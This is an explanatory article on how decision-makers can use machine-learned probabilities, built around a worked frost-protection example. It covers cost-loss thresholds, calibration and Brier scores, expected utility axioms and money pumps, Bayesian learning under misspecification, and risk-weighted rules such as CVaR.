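# Decision-making under uncertainty with machine learning: rules for choosing, what they assume, and when learned probabilities can be trusted

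## What a decision problem is and where a learned probability enters it

Decision-making under uncertainty is the choice of an action whose result depends on facts that nobody knows at the time. A bank, for example, lends before it can tell whether the borrower will repay. Decision theory, which studies such choices, separates how much each possible result matters to the person choosing from how likely it is. These likelihoods used to come mostly from records of past cases, expert judgment or physical models. Increasingly they come from machine learning, in which an algorithm fits a model's internal numbers, its parameters, to past examples. Machine-learning weather models, for instance, now rival or surpass classical numerical models on many measures, as Raeth and Ludwig (2025) note in *Forecast Skill Is Not Decision Skill*. Researchers disagree about how decision-makers should use learned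 probabilities.

The statistician Leonard Savage, whose 1954 axioms are the usual starting point, described a decision in terms of states, consequences and acts. Formenti (2026), in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification*, gives the scheme in modern notation: the states of the world list every way matters could turn out, and an act assigns a consequence to each state. Simeone (2026), in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification*, uses a close relative of this scheme for systems that learn. There is a state *s* that the agent cannot see, an observation *o* that it can, an action *a*, and a utility *u(s, a)*, which is a number for how good the action turns out to be in that state. The available actions may include abstaining and handing the case to a person. A forecast is a probability for each state given the observation, and the expected utility of an action is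 the average of its utilities weighted by those probabilities:

U(a) = Σₛ p(s | o) · u(s, a)

In practice the agent has only a model's estimate of the true p(s | o). The *plug-in rule* is to choose the action that would be best if that estimate were exactly right.

The running example is a fruit grower who must decide on a spring evening whether to protect a crop from frost overnight with heaters or covers. Protection costs 10 whether or not frost comes. Frost on an unprotected crop costs 100, and an unprotected night without frost costs nothing. A model predicts a 6% chance of frost. In *The Value of Frost Forecasting*, Baquet, Halter and Conklin (1976) simulated orchard operators' frost-protection decisions and valued the US Weather Service's frost forecasts at $5.39 per acre per day, compared with $8.57 for perfect forecasts.

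### How a model arrives at 6%

A classifier is a model that assigns cases to categories, here "frost" and "no frost", and most classifiers compute a probability first. Logistic regression is one of the simplest. Its inputs, or features, are measurements that the grower has in the evening. The model multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the products and a constant to get a score *z*, and converts the score to a probability with the function 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Suppose the features are the air temperature T, the dew point D (the temperature at which moisture in the air condenses), both in °C, and the cloud cover K, from 0 for a clear sky to 1 for an overcast one. Suppose training has produced the score z = 1.25 − 0.5T − 0.25D − K. On an overcast evening at 5°C with a dew point of 2°C, z is −2.75 and the probability of frost is 6%. With the same temperature and dew point under a clear sky, z is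 −1.75 and the probability is 15%.

The training algorithm adjusts the weights until the model gives as much probability as it can to what happened on past nights. A neural network works the same way but has many more weights and several layers of intermediate scores. This procedure does not guarantee that frost will follow six in a hundred of the evenings marked 6%, because the last step returns a number between 0 and 1 whatever the weights are.

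Weather models often produce a probability differently, by generating an ensemble, a set of alternative forecasts for the same period, and taking the share in which the event occurs. *MW-Nowcast* (2026), a system for forecasting extreme rain up to six hours ahead, counts the ensemble members whose rain rate reaches a chosen level. If three out of fifty members predicted freezing temperatures, the grower would get a probability of 6%. An ensemble of that size cannot produce 5%, because its probabilities change in steps of 2 percentage points.

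### The threshold

Write *p* for the probability of frost. Protecting costs 10 on any night, while leaving the crop alone costs 100 with probability *p* and nothing otherwise, which is 100p on average. Protecting is therefore cheaper on average when 100p > 10, that is, when the probability of frost exceeds 10%. With C for the cost of protecting and L for the loss that protection prevents, the condition is

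p > C / L

At a probability of 6%, leaving the crop unprotected costs 6 on average and protecting it costs 10, so the grower does nothing. At 15%, the probability under a clear sky, leaving it unprotected costs 15 on average, so the grower protects it.

*GenCast* (2023), which presents a learned weather model, credits the rule to work by Thompson in 1952 and Murphy in 1977. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) uses it outside weather forecasting, to decide whether to review an answer that may contain a fault before releasing it. If the probability of a fault is 30%, a review is worth doing when its cost is 20% of the loss it would prevent, but not when its cost is 40%.

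The threshold depends on the costs. If heaters saved only 80 of the 100, the grower's threshold would rise to 10/80, or 12.5%. Raeth and Ludwig model frost protection with different costs, in which protection costs nothing on a night when it saves the crop. In one of their settings, a missed frost costs 7 and needless protection costs 3, so the threshold is 30% if frost damage is all or nothing. They also model damage that increases gradually over a 3°C range, as it does in real plants.

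A forecast error matters only if it puts the probability on the wrong side of the threshold. A forecast of 1% where 3% was right changes nothing for the grower, but 9% in place of 11% changes the action. Raeth and Ludwig make the general point that forecast probabilities need to be reliable where the costs of the two actions cross, and hardly matter where one action is better whatever happens.

Even the right probability leaves some expense that could be avoided if the outcome were known. Suppose 6% is exactly correct for a hundred such nights. A grower who leaves the crop alone on all of them loses 600, while protecting it every night would cost 1,000. Someone who knew in advance which six nights would freeze would spend only 60. *Every pooling rule has its world* uses the true probability as the benchmark because no other probability forecast leads to lower average expense at any ratio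 of cost to loss.

### What the grower may not know

The 600 comes only from not knowing the outcome. The grower may also be unsure of the 6%. If it rests on 200 similar nights of which 12 froze, a standard 95% confidence interval runs from a little over 3% to a little over 10%, and the upper end is just past the threshold. The model may also be of the wrong kind. For example, if its data come from a weather station on a hillside but the orchard is in a hollow where cold air collects, more nights of hillside data would narrow the interval without bringing it closer to the true chance of frost in the hollow.

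Formenti names these layers using a classification by the economists Lars Peter Hansen and Massimo Marinacci. *Risk* is uncertainty about outcomes given one fully specified probability distribution. *Ambiguity* is uncertainty about which distribution among the decision-maker's candidates is correct. *Misspecification* is the possibility that none of the candidates is correct. *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues, 2020) argues that formal decision theory had largely neglected misspecification, although every model is a simplification and it is often doubtful that the candidates include the correct one.

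The distinction between risk and ambiguity goes back to the economist Frank Knight's *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921). Knight used "risk" for uncertainty that can be measured, by calculation or from the statistics of past cases, and "uncertainty" for the kind that cannot, usually because the situation is too unusual to group with others. Modern authors call the second kind ambiguity and use "uncertainty" for both. Knight held that the difference does not affect conduct in a single isolated case, since people turn their opinion into odds and act on it as they would on any other odds. Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 urn experiment became the standard challenge to that view.

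Laboratory evidence suggests that people treat the layers differently. In *Three Layers of Uncertainty*, Aydogan, Berger and colleagues offered 125 students bets on the colour of a card, with €20 for a win and nothing for a loss. For one deck, the students knew that two compositions were equally likely. For another, they knew the same two compositions were possible but not how likely each was. For a third, a different composition was also possible. On average, the students would give up 8.4% of their expected payoff to avoid the ambiguity and another 5.3% to avoid the possible misspecification. A follow-up with risk professionals supported the distinction. The experiment doesn't show whether a grower ought to share these preferences.

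Machine-learning researchers more often speak of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. *Aleatoric* uncertainty is randomness in the thing itself, which more examples of the same kind will not remove. *Epistemic* uncertainty comes from ignorance and shrinks with more data. Aydogan and colleagues match risk with the aleatoric kind and both ambiguity and misspecification with the epistemic kind. *Machine Learning* (2025), a review of the field, describes a narrower use of "epistemic" in machine learning, where it usually means uncertainty about a model's parameters after training. A measure of that uncertainty would miss the hillside problem entirely.

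The boundary between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty depends on how the problem is described. A coin toss is the standard example of aleatoric uncertainty, but *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) points out that someone who knew the coin's full physical state could predict the toss better than chance. *JUCAL* (2026) notes that measuring an additional feature can reduce uncertainty that looked irreducible, as a thermometer in the hollow would for the grower. Definitions of epistemic uncertainty also conflict. Take a belief split between two models, one certain of frost and the other certain of none. *Position* (2025), a critique of how researchers measure uncertainty, shows that epistemic uncertainty here is maximal if the term means disagreement, and close to zero if it means the number of models still possible. *Rethinking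 Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) finds the two-way division itself incoherent. The two terms are still useful for asking whether more data would help, but they are a poor basis for precise measurement.

### Checking the number against what happens

Nobody can check a single forecast of 6%, because the night either freezes or does not, but a long record of forecasts can be checked. A model is *calibrated* if, for every *p*, the event happens in a fraction *p* of the cases to which the model gives probability *p*. A model is *overconfident* if its probabilities are more extreme (nearer to 0 or 100%) than the observed frequencies support. The table shows two invented models on 500 nights, in five groups of 100.

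| Frosts in 100 nights | Model A's forecast | Model B's forecast | Model B's gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0% | 1 |
| 3 | 3% | 1% | 2 |
| 6 | 6% | 2% | 4 |
| 20 | 20% | 8% | 12 |
| 70 | 70% | 95% | 25 |

Model A is calibrated and Model B is overconfident in every row. The *expected calibration error* (ECE) is the average gap between stated probability and observed frequency across bins of forecasts, weighted by the number of forecasts in each bin. With one bin per row, Model B's ECE is (1 + 2 + 4 + 12 + 25)/5 = 8.8 points, or 0.088, and Model A's is 0.

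ECE depends on how the forecasts are binned. If all 500 nights go into one bin, Model B's average forecast is 21.2% against an observed 20%, and its ECE falls to 0.012 although no forecast has changed. Simeone lists this dependence among the defects of ECE, along with statistical bias. In real records, chance alone creates some gap in each bin, so even a perfectly calibrated model will usually have an ECE above zero. When there are more than two outcomes, the usual ECE checks only the highest probability in each forecast.

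The *Brier score* needs no bins. The University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores* explains its modern form for yes-or-no events, which is the mean squared difference between each forecast and the outcome, coded 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A lower score is better. Five nights are enough to show the calculation.

| Forecast | Frost? | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|
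| 3% | no | 0.0009 |
| 6% | no | 0.0036 |
| 20% | no | 0.0400 |
| 20% | yes | 0.6400 |
| 70% | yes | 0.0900 |

The mean is 0.155. If the true chance is *p* and the forecast is *f*, the expected score is p(1 − p) + (f − p)², which is smallest when f = p. A forecaster therefore gains nothing on average by reporting a chance higher or lower than they believe. Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau designed the score with this in mind. Brier wrote in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950) that a forecaster who puts down only zeros and ones without the skill to justify them "is fooling nobody but himself". The ten rain forecasts in Brier's example scored 0.19, against 0.42 for repeating the overall frequency of rain every time. The original formula adds the errors for rain and for no rain, so both figures are twice what the modern version would give.

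Suppose a third forecaster ignores the weather and announces 20% every night, the overall frequency, or *base rate*, of frost in the 500 nights. These forecasts are perfectly calibrated, because frost follows 20% of them, but they are useless for telling one night from another. Simeone proves that a predictor that always returns the base rate is calibrated whatever the problem. The next table gives all three forecasters' scores and the average cost to a grower who applies the 10% threshold to each.

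| Forecaster | ECE | Brier score | Cost per night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A (calibrated) | 0 | 0.093 | 6 |
| Model B (overconfident) | 0.088 | 0.109 | 8 |
| Always 20% | 0 | 0.160 | 10 |

A grower who gets a forecast of 20% every evening protects every night and pays 10 a night. Model B's fourth row is misleading because it gives 8% instead of 20%, but Model B is still the more useful of the two models. With perfect foresight, the grower would pay 2 a night.

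Weather researchers put such costs on a scale called relative economic value, where perfect forecasts score 1 and the best fixed policy scores 0. Model A scores 0.5 and Model B scores 0.25. But *GenCast* and *MW-Nowcast* report the highest value that any probability threshold could have achieved. Model B would also score 0.5 on that measure, because a grower who protected whenever Model B gave a probability above 5% would make the same choices as with Model A. *Early warning of road icing from antecedent meteorological conditions* (2026) states that its own figures of this kind are a potential maximum, and that the simple cost-loss threshold is optimal only for a perfectly calibrated forecast. A user who does not know how far off the probabilities are cannot count on reaching that maximum.

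### Where the positions part

Raeth and Ludwig define trusting a forecast as assuming that outcomes follow the distribution it gives. A grower who trusts the 6% forecast leaves the crop alone. Some argue that calibration is enough to justify this trust, and a proof supports them, within limits that the base-rate forecaster already suggests. Others would have the grower weigh the bad outcome more heavily than its probability warrants, act on a set of plausible probabilities, or rely on a set of outcomes with a guaranteed chance of containing the true one. Still others would train the model to be accurate where accuracy matters for the decision.

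Protecting the crop wastes 4 on average if the chance of frost is really 6%, and saves 5 if it is really 15%. A grower who thinks the two figures equally likely and averages them gets 10.5%, which is just above the threshold for protecting. If 15% seems much less likely than 6%, the weighted average falls below the threshold and the crop goes unprotected. A grower who guards against the worst plausible figure protects the crop in both cases, however small the chance that 15% is right.

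## Maximising expected utility with the best available probabilities

The grower who averages 6% and 15% into a single figure and compares it with the threshold is following expected utility theory. Under this theory, the decision-maker forms the best single probability they can for each state, taking their doubts into account, and chooses the action with the highest expected utility, so doubt about a probability needs no separate rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) describes this as the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality, which concerns how to choose means to one's ends. Its defenders derive the averaging from conditions on preferences, most of which seem modest on their own.

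### From preferences to utilities and probabilities

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published the standard derivation in 1944. Their objects of choice are lotteries, which assign known probabilities to outcomes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives their four axioms:

- *Completeness*: of any two lotteries, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them.
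- *Transitivity*: someone who finds B at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, finds C at least as good as A.
- *Continuity*: if B ranks between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
- *Independence*: if B is at least as good as A, then a lottery that gives B with probability *p* and C otherwise is at least as good as one that gives A with probability *p* and C otherwise, whatever C is.

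A person's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if the person always ranks lotteries by the expected value of some utility function *u*. The function is unique except for its zero point and unit, which are arbitrary, as on a temperature scale.

Continuity also lets us measure utility. Suppose losing the crop has utility 0 and an unprotected night without frost has utility 1. We then ask the grower how likely frost would have to be for protecting and not protecting to seem equally good. If the answer is 10%, not protecting has an expected utility of 0.9 at that probability, so protecting must also have a utility of 0.9. If the answer is 5%, protecting has a utility of 0.95. The threshold therefore depends on the grower's preferences as well as the price of heating.

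The probabilities in a lottery are given, but the grower's probability of frost is not. Leonard Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) extends the theorem to this case by deriving the probabilities from preferences as well. Suppose the grower can stake a prize either on frost or on drawing a red ball from an urn of 100. If they choose frost when the urn holds six red balls, and the urn when it holds eight, their probability of frost lies between 6% and 8%. Savage's six axioms ensure that such comparisons are consistent. Savage proved that anyone whose preferences satisfy the axioms ranks acts as if by expected utility, with a utility function and exactly one probability function. The calculation does not include a second number for how sure the grower is of that probability. Someone whose choices depend on such a number violates at least one of the axioms.

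The axiom most often at issue comes from the *sure-thing principle*. In *The Sure-Thing Principle*, Baccelli and Hartmann (2023) quote Savage's example of a businessman thinking of buying a property before a presidential election. He would buy if he knew the Democrat would win, and also if he knew the Republican would win, so he should buy without knowing. Savage used the principle informally to motivate two of his formal axioms. One says that if two acts have the same result whenever some event fails to happen, changing that shared result should not change the preference between them. Suppose heaters and covers save different amounts of fruit in a frost but both cost 10 on a warm night. The grower's preference between them should not change if both cost 12 on a warm night instead. Baccelli and Hartmann prove that, for anyone with complete and transitive preferences, this axiom is equivalent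 to reasoning case by case, as the businessman did.

The principle holds only if the choice does not affect which state occurs. Heaters warm the orchard, so "frost in the orchard" would be a bad way to define the state. "Air below freezing on the surrounding land" avoids the problem.

### Paying for nothing

One argument for the axioms is that people who violate them will pay for things they could have kept for free. Suppose a grower prefers heaters to covers, covers to sprinklers, and sprinklers to heaters, which violates transitivity. The grower owns heaters and pays a dealer a small fee to swap them for sprinklers, another to swap the sprinklers for covers, and a third to swap the covers for the original heaters. The grower ends up with the same heaters and less money. Economists and philosophers call such a person a money pump.

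A grower who foresees the whole sequence can stop after the first swap, so this version is weak. *Money-Pump Arguments*, a book-length defence of the axioms, repairs it by changing the offers. The dealer first invites the grower to pay a small fee to keep the heaters and end the bargaining. If the grower refuses, the dealer will offer covers for the heaters, and if the grower refuses again, sprinklers. At the last offer, the grower would take the sprinklers. The middle offer is therefore a choice between covers now and sprinklers later, and the grower would take the covers. That makes the first offer a choice between covers and heaters with a small fee, so the grower pays the fee, even though refusing every offer would have kept the heaters for free.

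A similar scheme works against someone who violates independence. Suppose they prefer A to B, yet prefer a coin toss between B and C to one between A and C. They hold the toss between B and C, and the dealer asks for a small fee to leave it alone. The dealer warns that if they refuse and the coin lands on B, they will be offered a swap of B for A. They know they would accept, so refusing the fee amounts to holding the toss between A and C, which they like less. They therefore pay to keep the toss they already had. For violations of continuity, *Money-Pump Arguments* finds only something close to a money pump, in which the dealer collects a fixed sum in return for an arbitrarily small chance of having to deliver anything.

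These schemes assume that only what can still happen should matter to a choice. A person who decides at the start to refuse every offer, and does so, loses nothing. *Money-Pump Arguments* replies that sticking to this plan means acting against one's current preference, and that someone who changes their preferences to fit the plan has conceded that the original ones were faulty. This reply is convincing for cyclic preferences but less so for preferences that violate independence, because a person may think that the risks they have already run are a legitimate reason to choose differently now.

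A Dutch book is a set of bets that together lose money whatever happens. Dutch books show that inconsistent beliefs can lead to a sure loss, as money pumps show for inconsistent preferences. A grower who believes there is a 10% chance of frost and a 95% chance of no frost would consider 10 a fair price for a bet that pays 100 on frost, and 95 a fair price for one that pays 100 on no frost. Buying both costs 105 and returns exactly 100. If the two beliefs summed to less than 100%, a bookmaker could profit by buying both bets from the grower instead. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti developed this argument. In 1955, John Kemeny and Sherman Lehman independently proved the converse, that no Dutch book with a finite number of bets can be made against beliefs that obey the probability axioms.

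The grower can decline to bet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* also describes Alan Hájek's "Czech book", a set of bets that guarantees a gain to the same incoherent person, who could sell both bets for 105 when together they are certain to pay out 100. Hájek repairs the argument by assuming that people accept bets that look better than fair as well as those that look exactly fair. Ramsey and de Finetti took the underlying fault to be a kind of inconsistency, which is present even if nobody offers the grower a bet, because the grower has put two prices on the same certain 100.

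Neither argument shows that the probabilities are accurate. A frost model that returns one number *p* and gives 1 − *p* to no frost passes the Dutch book test, however inaccurate *p* is. Coherence is a more demanding requirement when separate models answer related questions, because one model can give "frost before midnight" a higher probability than another gives "frost tonight".

### Undominated rules

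Abraham Wald reached Bayesian rules without assuming that anyone has degrees of belief. A decision rule assigns an action to each possible observation, and its risk in a state is its average loss when that state holds. One rule dominates another if its risk is never higher and is lower in at least one state. Suppose the sky is clear on 80% of evenings before a frost and on 30% of other evenings. The grower, who sees only the sky, has four simple rules.

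| Rule | Average cost if frost comes | Average cost if it does not | Best when the prior chance of frost is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never protect | 100 | 0 | below 4% |
| Protect if the sky is clear | 28 | 3 | 4% to 28% |
| Always protect | 10 | 10 | above 28% |
| Protect if the sky is overcast | 82 | 7 | never |

The last rule is dominated, because protecting on clear evenings costs less in both states. Each of the others is the best rule for some prior probability of frost, which makes it a Bayes rule. When the number of states is finite, every undominated rule is a Bayes rule for some prior. *Bayes Methods and Elementary Decision Theory*, a textbook chapter, explains this geometrically. Each rule, including random mixtures of rules, is a point whose coordinates are its risks in the different states, and together the points form a convex shape. An undominated rule lies on the edge of the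 shape nearest to zero, so a flat surface can touch the shape at that point without cutting into it. The slope of that surface gives the weights of a prior under which the rule is best. Conversely, any Bayes rule whose prior gives every state a positive probability is undominated.

Wald (1947), in *An Essentially Complete Class of Admissible Decision Functions*, proved under weak conditions that for any rule that is not a Bayes rule, some Bayes rule does at least as well in every state. The result is weaker when the unknown can take infinitely many values, such as a frequency anywhere between 0 and 1. Under regularity conditions, every undominated rule is then a limit of Bayes rules, but Charles Stein showed that such limits can themselves be dominated. Duanmu and Roy (2021), in *On Extended Admissible Procedures and Their Nonstandard Bayes Risk*, removed the regularity conditions by allowing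 priors with infinitely small probabilities. They proved that a rule with finite risk has an average loss within an infinitesimal of the minimum under some such prior exactly when no other finite-risk rule beats it by a fixed margin in every state.

Wald's theorem leaves the choice of prior open. Always protecting has the lowest worst-case cost in the table, and it is also the best rule for anyone who puts the chance of frost above 28%. A cautious grower can therefore accept the theorem and still always protect. The theorem excludes only rules that no prior supports, such as protecting just on overcast evenings.

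### Learning the probability

Bayesian learning provides the single probability that the theory requires. It starts with a prior distribution over a model's unknown parameters, then uses Bayes' rule to combine the prior with the data into a posterior distribution. Averaging the model's forecasts over the posterior gives the *predictive distribution* of the next outcome.

Suppose the grower has records of 100 similar nights, of which six froze, and treats every night as having the same unknown chance of frost, θ. A uniform prior gives all values of θ between 0 and 1 equal weight. The predictive probability is then

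P(frost) = (6 + 1) / (100 + 2) = 7/102 ≈ 6.9%

The uniform prior has the same effect as adding two nights to the record, one with frost and one without. The resulting probability of frost is below the 10% threshold, so the grower does nothing.

The posterior gives θ about an 11% chance of being above the threshold. A risk-neutral grower, who cares only about average cost, adds no safety margin for this. For a given θ, the expected cost of leaving the crop alone is 100θ, so averaging over the posterior gives 100 times the mean of θ, which already includes the high values. Simeone proves more generally that a risk-neutral agent with a correct model and prior needs only the predictive distribution from the data to choose its action.

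Ignoring uncertainty about θ can change the decision. After five nights without frost, the observed frequency is 0%, and a grower who uses it as the probability of frost would leave the crop unprotected. The predictive probability, which accounts for this uncertainty, is 1/7, or about 14%, so a grower who uses it would protect the crop. Nobody can compute the posterior exactly for a neural network, so practitioners use approximations.

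### Caution through curvature

So far the grower's utility has been proportional to money. Expected utility theory also allows a curved utility function, where each additional unit of money adds less utility than the one before. People with such functions are risk-averse, meaning they prefer a sure amount to a gamble with the same average.

Take utility to be the natural logarithm of wealth, and a grower whose wealth is 150, including the crop. Protecting leaves 140. Not protecting leaves 150 without frost and 50 with it. Protecting is better when

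p > ln(150/140) / ln(150/50) ≈ 6.3%

At 6.9% this grower protects. A grower with a wealth of 1,500 uses the same probability but has a threshold of 9.7% and does not protect, because the same loss is a small part of what they own. Curvature cannot express every kind of caution. The typical choices in the paired problems that Maurice Allais devised in 1953 violate independence, so no utility function fits them.

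If the grower's utility is a curved function of wealth at the end of the season, a probability for each night is not enough. A high θ would bring many frosts in the same season, so the grower needs the predictive distribution of the season's total.

### Small worlds, priors and wrong models

Savage doubted that anyone could apply the theory to everything at once, because they would have to list every state of the world and choose a single plan for the rest of their life. Savage called this "utterly ridiculous". The theory is for "small worlds", simplified problems such as the grower's, which has two states and two actions. Savage gave no general principle for choosing a small world and left the choice to judgment and experience. If the grower's table omitted a disease that spreads under covers, the answer would be coherent but wrong.

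According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Savage's theorem also assumes preferences over every assignment of consequences to states, including acts that nobody could perform, such as one that results in "fruit ruined by frost" on a warm night. The grower can use the rule without ranking impossible acts, but the theorem then gives the rule less support in practice than in theory.

The prior is a more practical worry. A grower whose earlier experience amounts to 20 frosts in 100 imaginary nights would combine it with the same record to get 26/200, or 13%, and protect the crop. Data usually overwhelm the prior when they bear on every parameter. After 1,000 nights with 60 frosts, the two growers' probabilities are 7.3% and 6.1%, and neither protects the crop. *Bayes Methods and Elementary Decision Theory* describes a case with ten billion categories, each with its own unknown chance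 of an event. Each draw comes from a random category, and the outcome is visible only with a known probability that varies by category. Most categories never appear in the data, so under a typical prior their posterior is the same as the prior, and the Bayesian estimate of the overall average fails. A simple estimator that divides each visible outcome by its known probability of being visible, then averages the results over all draws, is unbiased and becomes accurate as the draws accumulate.

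More data can also make a Bayesian confident in the wrong model. Robert Berk proved in 1966 that, under general conditions, when none of the candidate models is correct, the posterior settles on the one with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth. This divergence is the average logarithm of the ratio between an outcome's true probability and the probability the model gives it. Suppose the true chance of frost is 12%, and the grower considers only two models, which put it at 7% and 20%. Their divergences from the truth are 0.016 and 0.023. If the grower starts with even odds, 120 frosts in 1,000 nights will make the posterior favour the 7% model by about 680 to 1. The grower then stops protecting and loses 12 a night on average instead of 10.

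An expected utility theorist would say that the grower should have considered more models. That is easy here, since a uniform prior over all frequencies would have led to 12%. It is harder when the error lies in something the grower never thought to vary, such as the assumption that every night has the same chance of frost. Simeone therefore treats the Bayesian estimate as reliable only if the model and prior are valid, and some economists have built the fear of misspecification into the choice rule. Berk's result also shows that the model the posterior favours may not lead to the best choice. The 7% model is closer to the truth by the measure that determines the posterior, but the grower would have done better with the 20% model, which is on the same side of the threshold as the true frequency.

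## Giving more weight to bad outcomes: risk measures

Suppose the grower knows that the chance of frost is exactly 6%, so neither the prior nor a wrong model is a worry. Expected utility theory still ranks the two actions by their average utility. Some economists and philosophers object to this even when the probabilities are right, because a person may reasonably give the worst cases more weight than their probabilities. A curved utility function makes a heavy loss count for more, but a loss with a given probability still counts the same whatever the other possible outcomes are.

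### The Allais choices

The best-known evidence for this view comes from two choices that Allais (1953) posed to readers in *Le Comportement de l'Homme Rationnel devant le Risque*. The prizes were in French francs, which later experimenters usually convert to dollars.

| Option | 1% of cases | 10% of cases | 89% of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| B | nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
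| C | $1 million | $1 million | nothing |
| D | nothing | $5 million | nothing |

Many people choose A over B, because A is certain, and D over C, because 10% and 11% seem almost the same. Write u(0), u(1) and u(5) for the utilities of the three prizes. Preferring A to B means

u(1) > 0.89u(1) + 0.10u(5) + 0.01u(0), or 0.11u(1) > 0.10u(5) + 0.01u(0)

Preferring D to C means

0.10u(5) + 0.90u(0) > 0.11u(1) + 0.89u(0), or 0.10u(5) + 0.01u(0) > 0.11u(1)

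The two results contradict each other, so no utility function fits both choices. The choices conflict with the sure-thing principle because, as the table shows, the options within each pair differ only in the first two columns, and those columns are the same for both pairs.

The Allais pattern depends heavily on the stakes. Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko (2022), in *On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox*, reanalysed 81 experiments from 29 studies and called the pattern fragile, though likely when the prizes are large and hypothetical. In one such experiment with 236 people, 44% made the Allais choices and 7% violated expected utility in the opposite direction. The paper also describes a laboratory test with small real payoffs in which only 6 of 74 participants violated expected utility in either direction. These figures weaken the claim that expected utility describes people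 badly, but leave open whether someone who makes the Allais choices for large sums is making a mistake.

Small stakes cause a different problem for curved utility. Buchak's *Risk and Tradeoffs* cites a theorem by the economist Matthew Rabin about someone who, at any level of wealth, would refuse a coin toss between losing $100 and gaining $110. If a curved utility function explains the refusal, that person must also refuse a toss between losing $1,000 and gaining any sum, however large, though hardly anyone is that cautious.

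### Weighting outcomes by rank

Rank-dependent utility, which the economist John Quiggin introduced in 1982, fits the Allais choices by changing how probabilities enter the sum. Order the outcomes from worst to best. Start with the utility of the worst, then add each step up to the next, weighted by a function *r* of the probability of getting at least that far:

V = u₁ + r(P₂)(u₂ − u₁) + r(P₃)(u₃ − u₂) + …

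Here Pᵢ is the probability of an outcome at least as good as the *i*-th. If r(p) = p, the formula gives expected utility. If r(p) = p², possible improvements on the worst outcome get less weight than their probability, so someone who values money in proportion to its amount would value a coin toss between $0 and $100 at $25.

In *Risk writ large*, Thoma and Weisberg (2017) work through the Allais choices with r(p) = p² and utilities of 0, 1 and 2. Option A is worth 1 and B is worth 0.9901, while D is worth 0.02 and C is worth 0.0121, which matches the common preference for A over B and D over C. The same function makes the grower more cautious. At a 6% chance of frost, leaving the crop alone is worth −100 + 0.94² × 100, or about −11.6, and protecting it is worth −10. The chance of frost above which protection is the better choice falls from 10% to about 5.1%.

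Buchak, a philosopher, defends a version of this rule, risk-weighted expected utility, as a standard of rationality. It uses the person's own probabilities. In Buchak's account, utilities represent how much a person values each end, and probabilities represent how likely an action is to bring it about. The person must also decide whether to secure something modest or take a chance on something much better, which neither utilities nor probabilities determine. The function *r* represents the person's answer, and Buchak argues that rational people can differ in this answer just as they can differ in their utility functions.

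The drawback is that people may prefer not to have free information. If option B is changed to pay one dollar more than A in the 89% case, a person with r(p) = p² still prefers A. But if they can find out before choosing whether the 89% case has occurred, they would switch to B whatever they learn. If it has occurred, B pays a dollar more. If it hasn't, B offers a 10/11 chance of $5 million, which is worth about 1.65 to them, against 1 for A. Briggs (2015), in a review of Buchak's book *Risk and Rationality*, describes three ways of handling such cases. A naive chooser takes A and later pays to switch. A sophisticated chooser foresees the switch and pays not to learn. A resolute chooser learns the answer and sticks to A. Buchak rejects the naive way and accepts either of the others. Resolute choice faces the same objection as sticking to a plan to avoid a money pump, and sophisticated choosers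 may pay to avoid a forecast that an expected utility maximiser would be glad to have.

A separate difficulty, raised by Thoma and Weisberg, is that a risk-weighted value depends on how finely someone describes the outcomes. Three equally likely outcomes with utilities 0, 1 and 2 are worth 5/9 when r(p) = p². If we merge the lower two into one outcome at their own risk-weighted value of 1/4, the total drops to 4/9. Expected utility would not change if we merged them at their own expected utility. Buchak therefore applies the theory only to outcomes that include everything the person cares about, but a life with an extra million dollars may still go well or badly. Thoma and Weisberg represent this by replacing each prize with a bell curve centered on its utility, with a standard deviation of 0.2. Option A is then worth 0.887 and B 0.900, so the Allais pattern disappears. They found no other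 power of *p* that restores it. One reply is that people may decide for themselves how far ahead to look. The theory then needs an account of which descriptions are reasonable, since the description can change the choice.

### Value at risk and conditional value at risk

Banks, insurers and engineers usually measure bad outcomes directly in money. Let *L* be the loss and τ the fraction of cases that count as the tail. *Value at risk* (VaR) is the smallest amount that the loss stays within with probability at least 1 − τ:

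VaR_τ(L) = min { t : P(L ≤ t) ≥ 1 − τ }

A tail of 5% corresponds to the 95% level. At a 6% chance of frost, an unprotected crop has a VaR of 100 at the 95% level and 0 at the 90% level. The second figure would still be 0 if frost cost 100,000, because VaR does not depend on the size of losses beyond the cut-off. (Simeone proves that the action with the best VaR is also the best worst-case choice within a suitable prediction set.)

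*Conditional value at risk* (CVaR), also called expected shortfall, averages the whole tail:

CVaR_τ(L) = (1/τ) ∫₀^τ VaR_u(L) du

Of the worst 10 in every 100 unprotected nights, 6 bring frost and 4 do not, so their average loss is 600/10, or 60. Protecting costs 10 every night, including the worst ones, so the grower protects. The table compares the rules at a 6% chance of frost.

| Rule | Unprotected crop counts as a loss of | Decision at 6% | Protect when frost is likelier than |
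|---|---|---|---|
| Average cost | 6 | leave | 10% |
| Risk-weighted, r(p) = p² | 11.6 | protect | 5.1% |
| VaR, 90% level | 0 | leave | 10% |
| VaR, 95% level | 100 | protect | 5% |
| CVaR, worst 10% | 60 | protect | 1% |

The VaR thresholds equal the tail fractions and would be the same for any crop worth more than the heating. The CVaR threshold is the cost-loss ratio multiplied by the tail fraction, so it still depends on the costs. It also leads to cautious choices. At a probability of 6%, the grower protects the crop for any tail fraction below 60%, which costs 4 a night more on average than leaving the crop alone. CVaR is a rank-dependent rule, with utility proportional to money and an *r* that is zero up to 1 − τ and then rises in a straight line to 1, so it too violates the sure-thing principle.

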